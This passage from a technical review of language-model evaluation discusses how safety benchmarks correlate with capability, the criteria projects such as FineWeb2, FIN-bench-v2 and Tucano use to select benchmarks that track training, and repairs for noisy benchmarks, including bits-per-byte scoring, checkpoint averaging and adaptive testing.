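Desai and colleagues partly confirmed the result with newer and more numerous models. Their ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, although some of those correlations were negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

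*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a recorded series of agent actions is unsafe. The official F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also a weak measure here because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 (2 × 0.527/1.527, since 52.7 percent of the records are labeled unsafe), which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

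Their work also shows how unreliable comparisons of only a few models are. The correlation between the share of harmless records and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, seemed to rank models in opposite orders across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18.

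Other safety tests show hardly any link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a rating based on users' votes. Researchers therefore have to measure the link for each benchmark and metric.

### The circularity objection

If developers keep only benchmarks on which scores rise during ordinary training, they also end up defining ability as whatever web text teaches. The rising scores are then no longer evidence that training improves ability, because developers have removed the tests on which scores did not rise.

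In the Tucano results, such a filter keeps only the four benchmarks with a consistent trend, three of which are machine translations from English. It discards nine of the ten tests originally written in Portuguese, including the national school exam, the university entrance exams and the bar exam. These exams cover knowledge that a Brazilian user might well expect from a Portuguese model. Their free-answer format may partly explain the missing trend, but the filter removes them regardless of the cause.

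Selecting tests by their trend can also favor some kinds of reasoning over others. In Kearns's data, model size explains 52 percent of the variation in scores on Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12 percent on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. This difference is no reason to think Ruin Names is the better test of reasoning. Kearns also found that a group of skills needed for keeping track of several steps was mostly present in the largest models. A developer who selected tests using small models would probably have discarded the tests of those skills.

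The usual reply is that such selection serves a narrower purpose. A developer who trains small models to compare collections of text needs tests whose scores improve within a short training run. FineWeb2's developers chose tests for their multilingual text collection partly for this reason. Leaving the bar exam out of such an experiment is not a judgment of its worth. Even a flawed test can help with these comparisons. Chizhov and colleagues criticize HellaSwag but accept that it may give a "useful engineering signal" in combination with other benchmarks.

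The reply is sound as long as developers use the selected tests only for that purpose. Wang and colleagues, following work in educational testing, stress that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use.

Even experiments on training text remain somewhat circular. A developer who keeps the text that gives the best HellaSwag scores may favor text that resembles HellaSwag, at the expense of legal or regional material. The developer can check for this by holding back the rejected exams during selection, then running them on a model large enough to score above chance. If the chosen text raises scores on the selected tests but lowers them on the exams, compared with other text, the selection was too narrow.

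## Choosing, repairing or dropping a benchmark

The published rules for selecting benchmarks are meant for developers who compare collections of training text in short, cheap training runs. Someone about to release a legal assistant still needs to know how well it does on the bar exam, regardless of how its scores on the exam changed during training.

### Four criteria for short training runs

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) wanted tests that could show which ways of cleaning web text produce better models in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. For each language, they trained 1.46-billion-parameter models on several existing text collections, for about 30 billion tokens each. They then tested the checkpoints on 197 candidate tasks, using the cloze format wherever a task had answer options.

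They defined four criteria. In the formulas, M is the set of models for one language, m(s) is the score of model m at checkpoint s, n is the last checkpoint and b is the chance level.

**Monotonicity** is the Spearman correlation between training steps and scores, averaged over the models:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\rho\big(\text{steps}, \text{scores of } m\big) \geq 0.5$$

For a score that rises in a straight line, a correlation of 0.5 means a total rise of about twice the checkpoint noise.

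**Low noise** is the seed ratio. At each checkpoint, the mean score μ of four models trained with different seeds is divided by their standard deviation σ, and the ratios are averaged:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\frac{\mu_s}{\sigma_s} \geq 20$$

Free-answer tests are exempt. They are noisier, but the researchers wanted at least one per language, partly because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still reply in the wrong language.

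**Early scores above chance** compares the best final score with the noise at the end of training:

$$\frac{\max_m m(n) - b}{\sigma_{\text{end}}} \geq 3$$

where σ_end is the average of σ over the last five checkpoints.

**Consistent ordering** is the average Kendall correlation between model rankings at neighboring checkpoints in the second half of training. Penedo and colleagues could not find a reliable threshold for it, so they used only the first three criteria to choose which tasks to keep.

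The final list includes 84 of the 197 tasks (43 percent). One of the 84, the Chinese part of AGIEval, has a published monotonicity of 0.46, which is below the stated minimum.

Because the fourth criterion was left out, the Arabic version of the reading test Belebele passed with an ordering consistency of 0.13. Ties aside, this means that about 43 percent of model pairs swapped places from one checkpoint to the next. Scores on the test rise with training, but it would be little help to a developer choosing between two Arabic text collections.

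The noise criterion is also weaker than it looks, because the seed ratio includes points earned by guessing. On a four-option test, models scoring at chance pass if their scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 points or less. The third criterion has to exclude these cases, but it requires only that scores reliably differ from chance, even by a small amount. The published ratios for the Hindi version of MMLU imply a score less than three points above chance.

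Two collections of Chinese exam questions, CMMLU and C-Eval, had surprisingly high monotonicity (0.91 and 0.75), although the implied scores are only about five points above chance. The 28 small models that Du and colleagues trained stayed close to chance on C-Eval. The cloze format most likely explains the difference, which makes it more plausible that the Portuguese exams could also give an early signal in that format.

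### How other projects applied the criteria

The Finnish project described by Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, used the same four ideas with different formulas. The researchers trained five models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Four learned from Finnish text and one, as a control, from English. They kept the monotonicity limit of 0.5 but replaced the seed ratio with

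$$\frac{S - B}{\sigma} > 3$$

where S is the median of the last five scores, σ is their standard deviation and B is the chance level. They computed this for five wordings of each prompt and used the median result. Subtracting the chance level is a real improvement, since a model that guesses very steadily no longer passes.

They also required an ordering consistency of at least 0.7, which may be easier to reach than it seems. If the English model was part of the ranking and always came last, four of the ten model pairs could never change order. An overall value of 0.7 would then require a consistency of only 0.5 among the four Finnish models. As written, their separate rule for scores above chance cannot exclude any benchmark, because it requires a value of at least zero from a formula that never gives a negative result.

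Twelve of 23 candidate tasks passed. The Finnish versions of GSM8K and MMLU failed, as did a summarization test and seven tasks from the project's own earlier suite, including arithmetic and cause and effect. Adding one or five solved examples to the prompts raised scores by only about 5 percent, and the failed tasks still did not pass.

The answer format mattered much more. Kytöniemi and colleagues published results in two formats for twelve tasks. Without solved examples, ten tasks passed in the cloze format and four passed when the prompt listed the options. With five solved examples, ten and five passed. The questions and models were the same, so this is good evidence that the format can determine whether a benchmark seems to work.

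The researchers nevertheless kept every format of a task if any one of them passed, so the suite includes Belebele with listed options, although that version failed three of the four criteria. Average scores of four large models on that version also ranged from about 37 to 57 percent depending on the wording of the prompt. A developer who uses the suite to track a base model should check which format passed and keep the prompt wording fixed.

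Translated tests can be misleading when used to choose training text. A model trained on Finnish text machine-translated from English consistently beat models trained on text by Finnish authors. Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect that it had an advantage because most of the tests are also translations and probably share the style of its training text.

*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* tests LilMoo, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on ten Hindi benchmarks about every 10 billion tokens of training. It keeps HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU, Global PIQA, the Indian exam collection MILU and CSQA, in which the model fills in a missing name. It drops TruthfulQA, COPA, a set of movie reviews and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on the movie reviews were negatively correlated with training.

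*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* sets no numerical limits for choosing tests, and its decision on MMLU shows why limits help. It describes the MMLU scores as erratic, and they never reached five points above chance, yet it keeps MMLU as a reliable measure of progress. The developers also chose the tests using their own model's curves and then used those tests to compare it with other models, which could favor their model. Choosing tests with several unrelated models, as the Finnish and *FineWeb2* projects did, reduces that risk.

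### Sorting benchmarks by stage of training

A benchmark that is too hard today may be useful later in the same run. For Tucano 2, Corrêa and colleagues therefore sorted ten tests into two sets, based on the checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B:

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | ARC-Challenge, CALAME-PT, Global PIQA, HellaSwag, LAMBADA | ENEM, BLUEX, OAB, Belebele, MMLU |
| Intended use | Under 200 billion tokens | Over 660 billion tokens |
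| Average Spearman correlation with training | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Rescaled score of Tucano2-0.6B-Base | 40.3 | 1.0 |
| Rescaled score of Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 26.4 | 32.4 |

The last two rows rescale scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The new Tucano model is well ahead of Qwen3 on the easy set and far behind on the hard one, so reporting only one set would give a very incomplete comparison. Part of Tucano's lead on the easy set may come from tuning, because its developers adjusted their mixture of training text while watching the easy-set average. That set is therefore no longer an independent test.

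The token limits come from one multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. They might be lower for a model trained mostly on Portuguese, and a much smaller model might never score above chance on the hard set.

Corrêa and colleagues left out eight of the 18 test setups they analyzed. Most of the eight had weak trends, but the sentence-similarity test ASSIN2 STS had a correlation of 0.79, higher than those of three of the five tests in the easy set. Its scores changed by an average of 8.5 points between checkpoints, which makes it a candidate for repair.

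### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

The easiest repair is to rescore the same questions with a smoother measure. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte of the correct answer, where lower is better.

In the table, decision accuracy is the share of pairs of text collections that models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters rank the same way. Prediction error is the relative error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. Each cell gives the result for the original score, then for bits per byte.

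| Benchmark | Spread ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Prediction error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3 → 95.0 | 9.7 → 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3 → 95.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
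| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |

Decision accuracy improved on 90 percent of the 30 benchmarks, and prediction error fell on 73 percent. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing, so accuracy gives almost no information. Predictions became much worse on Jeopardy and SQuAD, two tests with short free-form answers.

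These numbers somewhat overstate how well the repair works. They measure how well bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, but a developer usually wants to predict how many problems the larger model will solve. The two can diverge. For example, a programming problem has many correct solutions, and a model that prefers a different one from the reference gets a worse bits-per-byte score.

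A sensible compromise is to use bits per byte for early decisions and return to the original score once the model is clearly above chance. Before relying on bits per byte, a developer can check that, among a few stronger models, those with fewer bits per byte also solve more problems. For multiple-choice tests, the relative probability of the correct option is often safer because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

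### Averaging out the noise

Averaging the scores of a few neighboring checkpoints requires no further testing if the developer has already tested them. Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the final checkpoints, in bits per byte, for both the small and the large models. Decision accuracy for the average over all 30 tasks rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Most individual tasks changed by less than one point. The researchers write that all but two tasks improved, but their published results show small losses on at least five, including PIQA and Social IQa.

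Forecasts improved more in some cases. Averaging the small models' checkpoints cut the prediction error from 7.5 to 3.9 percent on GSM8K and from 11.3 to 2.3 percent on a group of six math tests. The error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7 to 8.9 percent.

Averaging also helps a developer decide whether to stop a run early. Heineman and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which gives recent checkpoints more weight:

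$$\hat{m}_t = \alpha\, m_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{m}_{t-1}$$

At almost every point in training, rankings based on this average agreed better with the final rankings than those based on a single checkpoint. With α at 0.3, the average reduces independent noise by more than half but lags a steady rise by about 2.3 checkpoints. A developer should still compute correlations and error bars from the original scores.

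Another option is to average the checkpoints' parameters and test the merged model. Merging can hide real instability, such as the collapses that Wen and colleagues saw in OLMo3, and the merged model may be better than any of the original checkpoints. A curve should therefore use merged models at every point or at none.

For free-answer tests, sampling several answers per problem reduces the noise further. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems, scoring one answer per problem gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Averaging 16 answers per problem lowers it to 0.9 points, but generating the answers takes 16 times as much compute.

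A related score, called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. With a chance p of success on each answer, the expected score is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a question counts as solved when any of a model's answers is correct, a model with a 2 percent chance of being right per answer scores about 28 percent with 16 answers. This can raise scores on a hard test well above zero, but on multiple-choice questions it rewards guessing. Four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68 percent of the time, and 16 guesses do so 99 percent of the time.

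MaP, a method published in October 2025, combines merged checkpoints with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k sampled answers (here 16) is correct. It made scores on mathematics and programming tests more monotonic but scores on multiple-choice tests less so. Pass@k rewards guessing on multiple-choice questions, which probably explains at least part of that difference. It also does not measure reliability, since a user who gets only one answer does not benefit from the other 15.

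### Choosing better questions

Adding questions to a benchmark usually reduces noise, but some questions add more noise than information. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by spread ratio and added them one at a time, from highest to lowest. The top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and 2.6 points higher decision accuracy. On AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, six subtasks were enough for a gain of 5 points.

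Keeping only the subjects with higher ratios is the easiest repair to overdo. Even if all 57 subjects were equally good, some would have higher ratios by chance, and selecting those would make the benchmark look better on the same models. The developer should choose the subjects with one group of models and check them with another. Dropping subjects also reduces what the test covers. If the developer drops medicine and law because small models make no progress on them, the remaining score no longer measures broad exam knowledge, and the developer should not report it as MMLU.

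Removing questions because of visible faults is safer than removing them because of their effect on the curve. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag that keeps only the better questions. Kytöniemi and colleagues took an existing machine translation of GoldenSwag into Finnish, had people correct or remove faulty items, and used 1,000 questions. In the cloze format, this Finnish version passed all their criteria. Scores on the better questions therefore still tracked training, although this does not show that models need common sense to answer them.

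Valentin Hofmann and colleagues proposed a more flexible approach in 2025, called Fluid Benchmarking, which gives each model questions that match its level. It builds on item response theory, in which a question provides information p(1 − p) about a model that answers it correctly with probability p. The standard error of the estimated ability θ is then

$$\text{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

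Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4, and a model has ability 0. The full test estimates that ability with a standard error of 0.09. About 480 questions that the model answers correctly half the time would be just as precise, because each provides the maximum information of 0.25.

An adaptive test gives a model harder questions as it improves, so the test takes longer to saturate. But the developer needs estimates of question difficulty based on many other models' results, and these can be wrong for a model trained on unusual text. Two checkpoints may also answer different questions, which rules out a simple question-by-question comparison.

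Large projects sometimes drop a test that they could have repaired. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, removed BoolQ because its scores fluctuated, though rescoring it with probabilities might have fixed the problem. When many similar tests are available, dropping one often takes less work than repairing it. Dropping a test is harder to justify in Portuguese or Hindi, where few original tests exist.

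### From symptom to decision

The table lists the main patterns in benchmark curves. A benchmark can show more than one, and a developer should finish the check in the third column before acting on the fourth.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score fluctuates without a clear direction | Noise | Compute an interval for the gain and see whether a continuous measure rises | Repair: rescore, add questions or sample more answers |
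| The score stays at chance | The questions are too hard or the format is unfamiliar | Try the cloze format, relative probabilities and a stronger model | Keep for later training and use the cloze format until then |
| The score levels off near the maximum | Saturation or wrong answer keys | Run a harder test and have experts recheck the misses | Correct the keys or replace the test |
| The score rises early, then levels off well below the maximum | The model learned the skill early or is too small | Test earlier checkpoints and a larger model | Keep for early training or larger models |
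| The score falls or drops below chance | Drift towards one label or a real decline | Count the labels, rescore with probabilities and repeat with another seed | Rescore if labels drifted, keep as a warning if the decline is real |
| The score and held-out loss are both flat | The model is learning little from the extra tokens | Measure loss on several kinds of new text | Keep the test and examine the training data |
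| The score jumps after a change of training text | Practice on the task or contamination | Use new questions and give all models equal practice | Remove leaked questions and compare models after equal practice |
| The score rises almost as much without the question text | The answers give themselves away | Compare accuracy with and without the question | Remove those items or stop using the test as evidence of the ability |
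| The score stays flat and steady while good tests of the same ability rise | The test may measure something else | Have experts review the questions and labels | Drop if the review confirms it |

Corrêa and colleagues, for example, left TweetSentBR, the Portuguese test of sentiment in tweets, out of both sets. Its correlation with training was −0.08 in SmolLM3-3B. The test was not too hard for the model, which had already scored 49.2 percent, 16 points above chance, after 188 billion tokens.

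The scores changed by an average of 7.1 points between checkpoints. If those changes came only from independent, normally distributed noise in each score, the noise had a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The first row of the table therefore applies, and the check is to calculate an interval for the gain. Suppose the researchers tested about 120 evenly spaced checkpoints, one for every 94 billion tokens. A correlation of −0.08 then corresponds to a loss of roughly 2 points, with an interval for the gain from −6 to 2. If errors at neighboring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from about −8 to 5. That interval includes a gain of 3 points, so the data cannot show whether the score was flat.

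The fourth row may also apply. In the largest Tucano model, the correlation between score and tokens was 0.88 over about 49 checkpoints, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.93. That run ended at 515 billion tokens, a count SmolLM3-3B reached early in its training. The test may therefore be informative at first but too noisy to show the smaller gains later. The three smaller Tucano models had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.50, so the evidence for an early trend comes mostly from one model.

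The next step is to repair the benchmark. Detecting a 3-point gain with 16 checkpoints requires the noise to fall from 6.3 points to below about 1.9. When Corrêa and colleagues converted the ASSIN2 entailment test from free answers to letter choice, the average change between checkpoints fell by a factor of 3.6. The same reduction here would lower the noise to about 1.7 points, which is just enough.

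On ASSIN2, however, most of the trend disappeared along with the noise. The developer should therefore try the converted TweetSentBR on the public checkpoints of the largest Tucano model, where scores on the original version rose clearly. If the new scores rise there too, the developer should keep the converted test for roughly the first 500 billion tokens, and otherwise drop it from training curves. A company that wants to sort Portuguese tweets could still use the original test on a finished model if it averages several runs with different solved examples.
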